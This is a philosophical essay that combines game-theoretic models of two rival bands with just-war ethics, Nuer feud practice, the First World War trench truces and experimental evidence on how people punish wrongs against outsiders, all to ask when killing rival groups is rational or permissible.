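Killing also looks more necessary in this model than it usually would be, because each band survives or dies as a whole. In peace, the two bands have 11 units between them and need 12. If one person in twelve could find food elsewhere, and those who stayed could still gather as much, everyone else would survive. Real groups can also store food, eat less for a season or have fewer children. A band that kills its neighbours before trying any of these options can't claim that killing was necessary.

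At V = 5, even a band with the whole valley to itself would starve. An attack loses 10 units and saves nobody. So the argument for killing is strongest when there is enough food for some people but not for all, and it disappears when there isn't enough for anyone.

### Strength without scarcity

Nobody needs to starve at V = 10, but a strong band may still do better by killing. Suppose better weapons give one band a 0.9 chance of succeeding in a surprise attack. Attacking then has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80, compared with 70 from peace. With these numbers, attacking has the higher expected payoff whenever the chance of success is above 0.8, even if the neighbours are harmless.

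The weaker band can sometimes prevent an attack by giving the stronger band a yearly tribute. If the stronger band's chance of success is 0.85, an attack is worth 75 to it. A tribute of between half a unit and one unit would make peace worth at least as much, and would leave the weaker band with the 6 units it needs. At 0.9, the tribute must be at least a full unit, which leaves the weaker band with exactly enough to survive. Above 0.9, the weaker band cannot give enough to make peace worthwhile for the stronger one without starving.

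If both bands have the better weapons, a surprise attack by either succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Each band then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, but when both attack, each ends up with 40 instead of the 70 that peace would have given it. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both bands would benefit from a rule against killing if they could enforce it. If only the stronger band has these weapons, it has no reason to accept such a rule.

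### Whose interests, and whose permission?

An attack serves a band's interests at V = 7, and at V = 10 if the neighbours are more likely than not to attack or if the band is strong enough. It does not serve them at V = 5, or at V = 10 between equally strong bands that have good reason to trust each other.

These are the interests of the band as a whole, and the person who does the killing may not share them. A raider who dies gets no share of the valley, while a member who stays home gets one if the raid succeeds. Tooby and Cosmides count this kind of free-riding as one of the two biggest obstacles to the evolution of coalitions. An attack that benefits the band may therefore be against each fighter's interest, unless the band rewards those who go or punishes those who refuse.

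This gives a band a reason to honour its killers, but the payoffs don't determine which killings it will honour. At V = 5, a band might praise a revenge raid that saves nobody. At V = 7, it might forbid the only attack that could save it, perhaps because its members have married into the other band. In either case, when its members call a killing justified or unjustified, they may mean only that it followed or broke their own rules.

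For a contractarian, whether a killing is permissible depends on the rules both bands would accept. At V = 10, two equally strong bands would each gain 30 by replacing mutual attack with peace. If they can recognise each other as constrained maximizers, they have reason to keep a rule against killing, and a band that broke it would do wrong. But a constrained maximizer owes no restraint to neighbours who will attack anyway. At V = 7, both bands would accept the lottery if they could trust each other to keep to it. Without that trust, no workable rule forbids the killing. At V = 5, no agreement would help anyone, so a killing would be pointless but would break no rule.

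A band whose chance of success is above 0.9 has no reason to accept a rule against killing, even though it does not need the food to survive. Gauthier would appeal to his proviso, but it is doubtful that the proviso protects people when the strong have nothing to gain from dealing with them. A contractarian who leaves out the proviso has to accept that the strong band is permitted to kill.

### What self-defence and necessity ask

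In ordinary moral thinking, only what the victims have done or what the killing would prevent can justify killing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of justification. First, people may be liable to be killed, meaning they have no right against it in the circumstances, usually because they unjustly pose a threat. Someone trying to murder an innocent victim is not wronged if the victim kills him first, and is not permitted to fight back. Second, the killing may be the lesser evil. A bystander may divert a runaway trolley from five people even though it will then kill one workman. The workman keeps his right not to be killed, but the good of saving the five outweighs it.

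A victim may still have a complaint when the killing is justified as the lesser evil. In *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan says that the need to avert a disaster may justify killing an innocent person, but that the killing still wrongs the victim. Many people also think the victim's side is owed compensation. On Hobbes's account, the victim's side has no such claim where there is no law, and attackers and victims have the same liberty to fight.

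In the two-band model, the only fact about the neighbours that affects the band's choice is the probability that they will attack. If that probability is 60 per cent, waiting is worth 46 and attacking is worth 48, so the band does better to attack. This is true whether the neighbours are greedy or are frightened because the band has been raiding them for years. The difference is crucial to a claim of self-defence, because if the band's own unjust raids have made the neighbours likely to strike, the band poses the unjust threat.

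Timing also matters. In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan calls defence pre-emptive if it forestalls an imminent attack and preventive if it forestalls a later one. He does not think the difference is decisive. In one of his examples, an enemy has planned in detail how to kill you next week, when an illness will have paralysed you. The police don't believe you, and you have nowhere else to go. McMahan thinks you may kill the enemy now, because he has already begun to carry out the plan and is responsible for the danger.

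In another example, doctors discover that a five-year-old has genes that make him more than 99 per cent likely to become a serial killer. He has committed no crime. McMahan thinks it might be permissible to keep him away from other people for life, but that this would still wrong him, because a very high probability of future violence does not make him liable. Society would then have to make his life as normal and happy as it could. Killing him might be proportionate only if nothing else would prevent the murders.

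McMahan (2007), in his *Tanner Lecture Commentary*, thinks a similar idea best explains what Grotius and other classical writers on just war held about preventive defence. He says preventive war may be "prudentially rational" yet unjust if the people attacked have done nothing to make themselves liable. The same applies to the frightened band at V = 10. If its neighbours are planning a raid, the planners may be liable. But if the neighbours have done nothing and the band merely fears an attack, it may have a good prudential reason to kill them even though they are innocent.

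McMahan explains in *The Ethics of Killing in War* that just war theory has traditionally used "innocent" to mean currently harmless. By that standard, even people who have planned a raid are innocent while they sleep. McMahan prefers to ask whether someone is morally responsible for an unjust threat, so he could count the planners as liable to attack even then. On either view, most members of the other band, and certainly its children, would be innocent. A surprise attack that wipes out a whole band is therefore much harder to defend than one that stops its raiders.

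Schelling's burglar case raises a harder problem, because both people may be acting on reasonable mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a homeowner who sees an escaped murderer on the news, then mistakes his innocent twin for him at her door and aims a weapon at him. She isn't to blame for the mistake, but some philosophers think she is still liable to defensive force because she chose to threaten a man who had done nothing wrong. If two bands attack because each reasonably but wrongly believes the other is about to attack, neither may be to blame, but both may kill people who had a right to live. Each band can use prudence to decide when to attack, but not to determine who has wronged whom.

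### Killing neighbours who threaten nobody

At V = 7, the neighbours eat food that the other band needs, but they need not threaten anyone. A defence of killing them would have to appeal to necessity. That appeal has some force, because both bands will die if nobody acts. But killing one band saves only one other, whereas a lesser-evil justification normally requires saving many more people than one kills. Launching a surprise attack is also no reason for one band to live and the other to die, and a lottery would at least give both the same chance.

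Some philosophers hold that people may give their own lives extra weight, even when this means killing someone who isn't liable to be killed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they must then explain why this wouldn't permit a starving person to eat a baby. Defenders have proposed limits, but a starving band that kills its sleeping neighbours closely resembles the starving person whom those limits have to rule out.

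Necessity also requires people to use the least harmful means available. The band has a partial defence, since a lottery that nobody can enforce may not really be available to it, but it may well be able to send one person in twelve to look for food elsewhere. Even if every alternative had failed, necessity could show at most that the killing was permissible but still wronged the victims. Hobbes draws the much stronger conclusion that they suffer no injustice.

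At V = 5, everyone agrees that the band should not attack, but for different reasons. The attack fails the test of necessity because it harms people without saving anyone. In the model, the only objection is that the attackers lose 10 units by fighting. If they lost nothing by fighting, they would have no self-interested reason to hold back.

The disagreement is clearest when a strong band attacks peaceful neighbours at V = 10. The neighbours threaten nobody and the attackers have enough to eat, so the attackers cannot claim self-defence or necessity. A contractarian who starts from actual power has no objection once the attackers are strong enough.

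Contractarians can still explain part of the ordinary restriction on striking first. McMahan points out that most people believe the threats they face are unjust and those they pose are just. Any rule that permitted preventive war would therefore be constantly misused. In the valley, a rule that let each band attack whenever it felt afraid would give its neighbours more reason to fear it, and could turn a peace worth 70 to each into a war worth 40. Two bands that could hurt each other would both gain from a stricter rule, such as one that required clear evidence of preparations for an attack. But a band with nothing to fear from its neighbours would gain nothing by accepting it.

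## How can rival groups come to limit killing?

Two groups that can hurt each other would both gain from a rule against killing, but they have to enforce it themselves because no ruler governs them both. Within a group, people usually know who has broken the rules and can refuse to deal with that person. It is harder to single out the offender between groups, because the victim's people may know only which group the attacker came from.

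The political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled this problem in *Explaining Interethnic Cooperation* (1996). Members of two groups play a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, sometimes with someone from their own group and sometimes with someone from the other. People know how everyone in their own group has behaved in the past but cannot tell members of the other group apart. Fearon and Laitin found two main ways of keeping the peace. In a spiral equilibrium, one person's offence leads the victim's whole group to stop cooperating with the offender's whole group, and fear of this deters people from offending. In an in-group policing equilibrium, the victim's group ignores the offence because it correctly expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him.

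The payoffs from Claudia and Laura's exchange give a rough idea of when each works. Suppose x is the share of a person's encounters that are with the other group, and δ is 0.9. Cheating an outsider gains her one unit now. If this ends cooperation between the groups for good, she loses one unit in a share x of her later encounters, which comes to

x(0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 9x.

The threat of a spiral deters her only if at least a ninth of her encounters, about 11 per cent, are with the other group. If instead her own people refuse to cooperate with her, she loses 9(1 − x), where x is the share of her encounters that are with the other group. That deters her unless x is more than eight ninths.

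The fear of a spiral therefore barely restrains groups that rarely meet, and it gives a small group little protection from a large one. If 900 people and 100 people mix at random, members of the larger group have only about 10 per cent of their encounters with the smaller one, so the prospect of losing its cooperation would not deter them. Members of the smaller group would lose far more from a breach, because about 90 per cent of their encounters are with the larger group.

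Accidents can also end the peace. Suppose members of the two groups meet 50 times in every round, and each meeting has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident that looks like an attack. An accident will then set off a spiral in about 5 per cent of rounds, and the peace will last about 20 rounds on average. Under in-group policing, the same accident might lead a group to punish one of its members unfairly, but the peace would survive.

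In-group policing breaks down when a group cannot find its offenders, or when it protects or honours them. The other group must also believe that offenders will be punished, which is hard if it cannot see the punishment. Where policing works, it can protect even outsiders who are unable to retaliate, because what deters each person is punishment by her own group. But by the folk theorem, the same threats could also make people join raids on those outsiders. A group with nothing to fear from such outsiders has no obvious self-interested reason to prefer the norm that protects them.

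### Where cattle could settle a killing

The Nuer, a cattle-herding people in what is now South Sudan, traditionally had nobody with the power to enforce a verdict. *The Nuer* (Evans-Pritchard, 1940) describes how they nevertheless settled killings. The killer hurried to the homestead of a leopard-skin chief, a ritual mediator, where nobody could shed blood. The victim's kin watched for a chance to spear him if he left, and also had the right to kill his close relatives on his father's side.

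After some weeks, the chief would find out what cattle the killer's kin owned and offer them to the victim's kin. Full compensation was forty to fifty head, but the killer's people could go about fairly safely once they had handed over about twenty. The victim's kin used some of the cattle to marry a wife in the dead man's name, so that he would have heirs.

This arrangement partly resembles both of Fearon and Laitin's equilibria. The victim's kin threatened a group, but the group was small and its members had good reason to help the killer pay. Evans-Pritchard thought fear of a blood-feud was the main guarantee of life and property within a tribe.

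The Nuer guaranteed compensation for a killing only within the tribe. Men of the Lou tribe told Evans-Pritchard that they had compensation for killing among themselves but not with the Gaajok or the Gaawar, two other Nuer tribes. If a man killed someone from another tribe, nobody owed any cattle and there was no procedure for ending the dispute. Evans-Pritchard used this difference to decide where one tribe ended and another began.

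| The victim's group | Compensation for a killing | Limits on fighting |
|---|---|---|
| Same village | The killer's kin paid quickly | Men used clubs, not spears |
| Distant section of the same tribe | People agreed that they ought to pay, but often didn't | Men used spears, but a killer could take refuge with a chief |
| Another Nuer tribe | None | Fighters left women and children alone, took no captives and burned no huts |
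| The Dinka, a neighbouring people | None | Raiders clubbed older women and babies to death and captured younger women and children |

The boundary within which people paid compensation for killings could move. In one tribe, so many people died in fighting between two sections that the sections stopped paying each other compensation. Evans-Pritchard also heard that the Lou and the Gaajok had paid each other compensation for a time, when two Lou prophets were at the height of their influence.

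Contact explains part of the pattern. Neighbours quarrelled more often than distant groups, but they had to settle because they could not live together during a feud. In the drier east, where tribes were larger than in the west, whole villages had to share pools and cross one another's land in the dry season. Evans-Pritchard thought harsher seasons required more forbearance. In this case scarcity may have widened the group within which people could settle a killing. But Evans-Pritchard also thought cattle plague had intensified the raids on the Dinka.

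The Dinka were not especially foreign to the Nuer, who lived more like them than like any other neighbour and readily took them in during famines. But the Dinka had large herds, and the Nuer thought them poor fighters, while they considered war between Nuer tribes fierce and dangerous. A contractarian would expect roughly this pattern, in which the Nuer had rules of war for enemies who could hit back and hardly any for those who couldn't. Kinship could also explain it, since many Nuer had relatives in neighbouring Nuer tribes. Evans-Pritchard's evidence, much of it from what Nuer men told him, is not enough to separate the two explanations.

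### How honour deters attacks and prolongs revenge

A reputation for revenge deters attacks, but a family that considered only its future interests might still leave a killing unavenged rather than risk another life. Honour makes the threat of revenge credible because the family would be ashamed not to carry it out. Nuer parents encouraged their children to settle every dispute by fighting, and Evans-Pritchard writes that courage was a man's only immediate protection against aggression.

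The trouble is that the same sense of honour keeps a feud going. Suppose, for illustration, that a killer would gain 2 units by killing someone and lose 10 if the victim's family took revenge. He is deterred if the chance of revenge is above 20 per cent. If each killing provokes another with probability r, one killing leads on average to

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

deaths, including the first. That comes to 1.25 deaths when r is 0.2, and 10 when r is 0.9. So once families are vengeful enough to deter this killer, any greater readiness for revenge just makes the remaining killings more costly. A family may still want a fiercer reputation than its neighbours, because attackers who can choose their victims will pick the family least likely to respond.

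Sugden's strategy of punishing only the guilty would avoid cycles of retaliation, but feuding families rarely agree about who is guilty. Each sees its own last killing as a just response and the other side's as a new offence.

Compensation can take the place of revenge, but honour makes it awkward for the victim's kin to accept. Among the Nuer, the kin had to refuse the chief's first offers even if they wanted the cattle. He argued with them, and might threaten to curse them, until they could say that they were giving way only to honour him. Even then, they prayed that the wife they had married to the dead man's name would bear a son to avenge him, and Nuer told Evans-Pritchard that a feud never ends.

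### Truces in the trenches

Opposing soldiers on the Western Front in the First World War had orders to kill each other, but in many places they avoided it. In *Excerpts from The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod relies on a study by the sociologist Tony Ashworth, who collected diaries, letters and memoirs from nearly all of the 57 British divisions. Axelrod treats the opposing battalions, each of about a thousand men, as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Weakening the enemy always helped in case a major battle came, but both sides preferred mutual restraint to mutual fire. Because the lines hardly moved, the same units faced each other long enough for retaliation to matter.

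Informal truces between British and German units often began at mealtimes, or in weather too bad for fighting. Soldiers left the enemy's ration wagons alone because the enemy could shell theirs. German snipers fired at a spot on a cottage wall until they had cut a hole in it, which showed the British that they could have hit soldiers if they had wanted to. Units often answered a serious breach by doing two or three times as much damage in return. When a battalion left the line, it explained the local understandings to its replacement. In one sector the British fired an evening gun so punctually that some German soldiers crawled out to watch the shell burst. The firing looked aggressive to headquarters, but its regular timing let the enemy know exactly when to take cover.

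Some soldiers came to care about more than avoiding retaliation. Once, when British and German soldiers were standing in the open on their parapets, German shells landed nearby. A German soldier climbed back up to apologise, said he hoped nobody was hurt, and blamed the Prussian artillery. Axelrod thinks cooperating had changed what the men wanted.

Commanders on both sides hated these truces. They could stop open ones with courts martial, but they couldn't easily tell whether a man was missing on purpose. They had more success with raids, in which ten to two hundred men attacked an enemy trench, because a real raid produced prisoners or casualties. After a raid, neither side knew what to expect from the other, and soldiers felt they owed revenge to their dead comrades. The British command had begun raiding mainly to show the French that it was doing its part. According to Axelrod, it destroyed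 the truces without fully realising it.

In *Methodology as ideology*, the statistician Andrew Gelman rejects Axelrod's use of the prisoner's dilemma. He argues that soldiers generally weren't in one, because holding their fire immediately reduced their own risk. In a Good Authority post, he credits the political scientist Joanne Gowa with making the same point in 1986. If they are right, the men had good reason to hold their fire even without future cooperation to protect, and the question is how armies got them to shoot.

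This is convincing for a rifleman who would draw fire by shooting, but less so for artillery gunners, who were much less exposed to retaliation than the infantry. The infantry gave gunners delicacies and asked them not to start trouble, evidently because they expected the enemy to make them suffer for what their own gunners did. So the trenches are still reasonable evidence that enemies can restrain each other through fear of retaliation, though weaker than Axelrod suggests.

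### When states obey the laws of war

Unlike soldiers in the trenches, who had to work out their rules by trial and error, states can write theirs down in advance. Morrow (2009) argues in *The Laws of War as an International Institution* that treaties help each side know what to expect from the other. But a treaty also has to give states a reason to comply, since countries already at war have no harsher sanction left to threaten each other with. According to Chilton's review, *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow's later book uses data on wars between states from 1899 to 1991. For each pair of enemies, Morrow rated how well each side complied on issues such as poison gas and the treatment of prisoners.

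Morrow found that states tended to answer violations with violations. These responses were between 28 and 162 per cent stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty, and full compliance was also somewhat more likely. Democracies that had ratified a treaty behaved better than those that hadn't, which had the worst record of all states, partly because of aerial bombing, which no treaty specifically addressed. Ratification made little difference to non-democracies unless their enemy had ratified too. Morrow concludes that moral restraint does not explain this pattern well, because it should have led democracies to behave better even without a legal obligation.

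Retaliation was far from exact, as the two sides' levels of compliance differed more often than they matched. Morrow also cannot tell how often the threat of retaliation succeeded, because two sides that both obeyed a rule may have done so for other reasons.

What a rule covered mattered as much as reciprocity. Compliance was best for chemical and biological weapons and worst for the treatment of civilians, a difference of about one level on a four-level scale. Soldiers can use gas only if their commanders supply it, but any armed soldier can kill a civilian. The other side may then be unable to tell one soldier's crime from his government's policy, the same problem that accidents cause in a spiral equilibrium. Civilians also often cannot retaliate against an army.

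Relative power had little effect on compliance, which is somewhat surprising if restraint depends on the victims' ability to retaliate. But even the weaker side in these wars was a state that could fight, so the result may not hold for people with no army.

During the Second World War, about 4 per cent of western prisoners of war and 57 per cent of Russian ones died in German camps. Germany and the western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. Chilton considers this the clearest illustration of Morrow's argument. However, the Nazis regarded Slavs as racially inferior, and might have let Soviet prisoners die even if the Soviet Union had ratified the treaties.

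Outside powers may partly protect civilians who cannot protect themselves. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* argues that warring states may spare civilians if they expect strong enough pressure from other countries. The account then covers some people who cannot retaliate, but only if someone powerful takes their side.

### Did the soldiers agree to it?

The laws of war allow soldiers on either side to kill enemy soldiers but not civilians, even if one side is plainly the aggressor. Many philosophers have defended this distinction by saying that civilians are innocent. In *Conventions and the Morality of War* (1975), George Mavrodes pointed out that a civilian may enthusiastically support an unjust war while a conscript on the same side does not want to fight. If guilt determined who could be killed, the conscript would have the better claim to be spared.

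Mavrodes thought the distinction rests on a useful convention. He imagined countries settling their disputes by single combat between two champions, which would save many lives. But the losing country would be tempted to fight on, like the band that lost the lottery for the valley. Sparing civilians is a more modest limit on killing, and armies have sometimes kept to it. Mavrodes held that once such a convention exists, people have a moral obligation to keep it, just as they must drive on the agreed side of the road.

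Limits on killing are harder to keep than the rule about which side of the road to drive on, because an army may gain a lot by bombing a city, while a driver gains nothing by switching sides. Such limits therefore need a threat behind them, usually that the enemy will do the same. *Reciprocity and the Law of War (2009)* finds this threat in the law itself, which developed from rules that let a state suspend its obligations when the other side broke them.

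But if one government starts bombing cities, the children in its own cities have not broken any agreement. A convention that lapses when one side violates it gives the other side no reason to spare them. Mavrodes could appeal to moral reasons that don't depend on conventions, but those reasons, rather than the convention, would then protect the children.

Yitzhak Benbaji and Daniel Statman developed a fuller account in *War by Agreement* (2019). They call it contractarian, but they assume more than Gauthier does. They hold that people have rights before any agreement, including the right not to be killed, and that the terms must be fair as well as mutually beneficial. Benbaji and Statman argue that states need armies that will obey orders without each soldier first judging whether the war is just. States therefore accept rules that let soldiers on both sides fight. In return for this permission,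 soldiers give up their right not to be attacked by enemy soldiers. Civilians give up nothing, so an army that deliberately kills them still violates their rights.

The main objection comes from McMahan's work on liability. Suppose a country invades its peaceful neighbour, and a woman joins the neighbour's army to defend her home. She threatens only people who have no right to be there, so on McMahan's view she has done nothing to make herself liable to be killed. An agreement between governments can't change that. She accepts a risk of death by enlisting, but that doesn't give the invaders permission to kill her. Even if she had given permission, that would remove only her own complaint, and the invaders would still need a good reason to kill people for the sake of an unjust war.

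Benbaji and Statman can agree that the soldier isn't liable in McMahan's sense. They think she has waived her right not to be attacked, as a boxer who has done nothing wrong waives the right not to be hit. She took on a role with publicly known rules, and she benefits from those rules because they protect her country's civilians and help it keep an army that can defend it. This reply is fairly strong for someone who volunteered in peacetime, but much weaker for a conscript who would go to prison for refusing, or for someone who picks up a rifle because the invaders have reached her street.

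A defender of the agreement could say that people gain and lose rights under fair and beneficial rules that their society actually follows, even if they never freely chose those rules. But this defense depends largely on the rules being fair, and McMahan can ask what is fair about a rule that lets an aggressor kill those who resist him.

The two sides disagree less about the law. McMahan also thinks the legal rules should be the same for both armies, since each usually believes its cause is just and no impartial judge is available. He differs only in thinking that an aggressor's soldiers do wrong when they kill defenders, even within those rules.

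For outsiders, the most important part of Benbaji and Statman's account is the right not to be killed, which it assumes people have before any agreement. A people with no army and no treaties has waived nothing, so its members keep that right. This is far better for them than Hobbes's view that there is no injustice without a covenant, but the right does not come from the agreement.

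## How do people treat outsiders, and does scarcity make it worse?

Even if outsiders have a right not to be killed that exists before any agreement, people may not respect it. If moral rules are terms of cooperation, we would expect people everywhere to praise conduct that helps their own group cooperate and to care less about how its members treat strangers. Researchers can't run experiments on killing, so much of the evidence is indirect.

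### What sixty societies praise

Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, tested the theory that moral rules are solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. They used game theory and evolutionary biology to predict that people in every culture would consider seven kinds of conduct good: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting possessions. Bravery and deference are on the list because rivals who can see which of them is stronger may settle a dispute without fighting.

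The researchers searched an archive of ethnographies for passages about right and wrong in 60 societies, a sample designed to represent all the world's regions. For each society, the archive held at least 1,200 pages of reliable description, and at least one anthropologist had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. The search produced 3,460 paragraphs. Two of the researchers read them all and noted whether people regarded any of the seven kinds of conduct as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers' initial agreement was only moderate overall. It was poor for fair division because the third reader had counted every kind of sharing. They resolved every disagreement through discussion.

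Of the final 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who were said to admire open theft because it shows that the thief isn't afraid of anyone. Seven other passages about the Chuuk supported respect for property.

| Conduct | Societies, out of 60, with evidence that people considered it good |
|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 |
| Helping kin | 47 |
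| Helping one's group | 44 |
| Returning favours and injuries | 43 |
| Deferring to superiors | 35 |
| Being brave | 32 |
| Dividing disputed goods | 9 |

Some of the gaps probably reflect incomplete records, since the researchers found more of the seven in societies that anthropologists had described at greater length. A 2024 computer analysis of texts on 256 societies again found most of the seven in most societies.

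This is good evidence that people almost everywhere praise cooperation, but weaker evidence that morality consists of cooperation, because the researchers looked only for cooperative conduct. In a comment published with Curry and colleagues' survey, the psychologist Paul Bloom points out that they would have to show that people don't moralise anything else. People everywhere seem to care how others treat the dead, and many condemn sexual acts that have no obvious connection with cooperation. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban add that some moral rules prevent cooperation. A ban on selling kidneys, for example, stops exchanges that both parties want. The philosopher David Wong thinks that morality also helps people to order their own conflicting motives. Curry and colleagues reply that much of sexual morality may turn out to concern cooperation, but accept that they have yet to show this.

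The survey also provides little evidence about how people treat outsiders, because of how the researchers defined the seven kinds of conduct. They counted going to war to defend one's group as helping the group, and seeking revenge as reciprocity. Their definition of respect for property included not stealing "from your group at least". A society whose members never robbed each other but admired raids on neighbouring societies could therefore have counted as respecting property.

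In their reply to Bloom, Curry and colleagues use the theory to predict how people judge harm, including harm to outsiders. They expect people to condemn harm that undermines cooperation, such as battery, but not harm as such. They expect people to approve of harm that supports cooperation, such as punishment, and to regard harm as morally neutral when one side can gain only at the other's expense, as in some conflicts between groups. The Hobbists took a similar view of killing the Greens, although Curry and colleagues are describing what people believe, not defending it.

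Their survey did not test this prediction, and it may be hard to test. When Nuer tribes fought each other, for example, they left women and children alone. A defender of the theory could say that these tribes still had something to gain from each other, so their wars were not purely competitive. Unless researchers can tell in advance which conflicts leave room for mutual gain, any restraint between enemies will seem to fit the theory.

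### Who punishes a wrong against an outsider?

In an experiment published in 2006, the economists Helen Bernhard, Urs Fischbacher and Ernst Fehr tested more directly how people treat outsiders. Members of the Wolimbka and the Ngenika, two clans in Papua New Guinea that were not hostile to each other, played a three-player game. One player, the dictator, received 10 kina, about a good day's wages, and decided how much to give to a recipient. A third player received 5 kina and could spend up to 2 of them on punishing the dictator, who lost 3 kina for each one spent. The players knew each other's clans but not each other's identities. Before learning what the dictator had done, the third player chose a punishment for each possible gift from 0 to 10 kina.

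A dictator who gave away half and escaped punishment went home with 5 kina. One who kept everything went home with 7 if the third player spent 1 kina on punishment, and with 4 if the third player spent 2. So keeping everything made financial sense unless the dictator expected the full punishment. A purely self-interested third player would have spent nothing, because punishing brought no reward.

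*Beware of the Others?* (2006), a blog article about the experiment, describes how punishment varied with the players' clans.

| Who belonged to the punisher's clan | How severely people punished low gifts |
|---|---|
| Only the recipient | Most severely |
| The dictator and the recipient | Severely |
| Only the dictator | Much less severely |
| Neither | Much less severely |

In all four cases, people punished dictators more for giving less. Someone who gave little to an outsider risked some punishment even from their own clan. But punishers protected victims from their own clan far more than other victims, whichever clan the dictator came from. Dictators expected punishers from their own clan to be lenient, and gave less when the punisher was from their clan.

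Bernhard and colleagues also estimated how much dictators would have given if they had not expected punishment. The estimate was 57 per cent of the average gift when the recipient belonged to the dictator's clan, but only 20 per cent when the recipient was an outsider. By this estimate, dictators gave outsiders most of what they did because they feared punishment.

This is a problem for in-group policing, which depends on people punishing members of their own group for the sake of outsiders. The players in the experiment did little of that. A group that polices itself well probably needs another motive, such as fear of what the victim's people will do. However, the experiment concerned a day's wages, and the players may not have thought that anyone owed an outsider an equal share. They might have been much more willing to punish a clan member who killed an outsider.

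Later experiments have found the same bias in somewhat different forms. *Social Identity and Punishment* (Butler, Conzo and Leroch, 2014) reports that a study of army platoons found roughly what Bernhard and colleagues had. When the researchers who ran that study created new groups in the laboratory, people punished outsiders more harshly whoever the victim was. The researchers suggested that people feel a special empathy for members of their own group only when real social ties connect them.

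Butler and colleagues tested this suggestion in Rome. They divided 100 students into groups at random and asked how much they would pay to impose a small, fixed punishment on someone who had treated another player unfairly. The students would pay more when an outsider had wronged an insider than when one insider had wronged another, so even a meaningless division can make people side with their own group's victims. Another 96 students who weren't put in groups punished much as the others had punished insiders. This suggests that people may treat strangers as insiders until someone divides them into groups, though students in one city already have a lot in common.

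Some people will also pay to harm outsiders without particular provocation. Butler and colleagues describe an experiment in which two groups could pay to destroy each other's money over ten rounds. On average, people did so in 13 per cent of their choices, although they gained nothing by it. A symbolic reward worth less than the price of the attack tripled the rate. But other experiments have not found this pattern, so the evidence does not show that people generally enjoy hurting outsiders.

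### Could generosity and hostility have evolved together?

Generosity to insiders and hostility to outsiders both seem to harm the individual. A generous person makes sacrifices to help others, and a hostile one loses the chance to trade and may die in a fight. In *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, Choi and Bowles (2007) used a computer simulation to test whether the two traits could have spread together when neither could have alone.

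They simulated 20 groups, each with 26 members per generation. Each person is either generous or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. A generous person gives up 0.01 units to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. Her own share is 0.02/26, or about 0.0008, so she loses about 0.009 overall. Tolerant people gain from peaceful dealings with another group, by up to 0.026 if everyone in that group is tolerant, while hostile people gain nothing. So within any one group, people who are tolerant but not generous do best.

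War can reverse this. Only people who are both generous and hostile fight, because the others are unwilling either to risk their lives for the group or to attack outsiders. If T₁ and T₂ are the shares of tolerant people in two groups that meet, the chance that they are hostile to each other is

1 − T₁T₂.

If two groups are hostile, the chance of war equals the difference between their shares of fighters, so evenly matched groups rarely fight. Suppose fighters make up 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other, and tolerant people make up 30 and 50 per cent. The chance of hostility is 1 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85, and the chance that hostility leads to war is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the overall chance of war is 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.17. In a war, 14 per cent of the fighters on both sides die. If the stronger group wins, it also kills half of the losing group's survivors, and the winners' children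 take their places.

The simulated population was usually in one of two states. In the peaceful state, most people were tolerant but not generous, about 4 per cent were fighters, and 24 per cent of dealings between groups were hostile. In the warlike state, two thirds of the population were fighters and three quarters of dealings were hostile. The population could move from peace to war in fewer than 200 generations, or about 5,000 years. Fighters did well in the warlike state because their groups tended to win against groups with fewer fighters. But an individual fighter would usually have had more children by becoming tolerant or selfish.

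People who were both generous and tolerant were uncommon in either state, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that kindness within a group will naturally extend to its neighbours. But Choi and Bowles deliberately left out other ways generosity might have spread, so their model shows that war could have helped it evolve without ruling out other explanations. They also say that there is no evidence for the genes they imagine, and that upbringing and teaching can readily redirect or override hostility to outsiders.

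Choi and Bowles think their model can explain the results from Papua New Guinea. But Bernhard and colleagues, who reported those results, found them puzzling for theories of this kind, in which altruism spreads because less cooperative groups die out. The puzzle was that people also shared with outsiders and punished on their behalf. Choi and Bowles would attribute such behaviour to generous, tolerant people, but these people are a minority in both of the model's stable states, so this explanation may not be enough.

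Researchers also disagree about how violent early human life was. In the model's warlike state, 3.6 per cent of the population die in war in each generation. Choi and Bowles cite an estimate, from archaeology and studies of recent foragers, that is more than three times as high, so they don't think their model assumes too much warfare. In *Lethal Aggression in Mobile Forager Bands and Implications for the Origins of War*, Fry and Söderberg (2013) examined 148 killings in 21 societies of nomadic foragers. More than half were committed by a single killer. Most were accidents, executions within the group, or the result of personal quarrels or family disputes, and few looked like war.

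If Fry and Söderberg's sample is typical of early humans, the model's peaceful state may describe them better. But people in that state are mostly not generous, so the model would not explain human generosity. Recent foragers may also be a poor guide to people who lived tens of thousands of years ago. War is a possible explanation of human generosity, but nobody has established it.

### Does scarcity lead to killing?

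In the valley model, attacking becomes the better choice when there is enough food for one band but not for both. The simulation of early warfare doesn't test this, because it doesn't measure how much food there is. *Resource Scarcity Drives Lethal Aggression among Prehistoric Hunter-Gatherers in Central California* (Allen et al., 2016) provides a better test. It compares injuries on thousands of skeletons from roughly the past 1,500 years, up to about the time Europeans settled the region. Wounds from arrows and other sharp weapons were more common where the land was less productive. Land productivity predicted these wounds better than the complexity of a society's political organisation did. Skull injuries from blunt weapons were not related to either.

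This fits the valley model fairly well, but an arrow wound does not show who shot the arrow, and some victims may have been killed by their own people. The researchers also measured productivity with modern satellite data, so they compared less productive places with more productive ones, not bad years with good ones.

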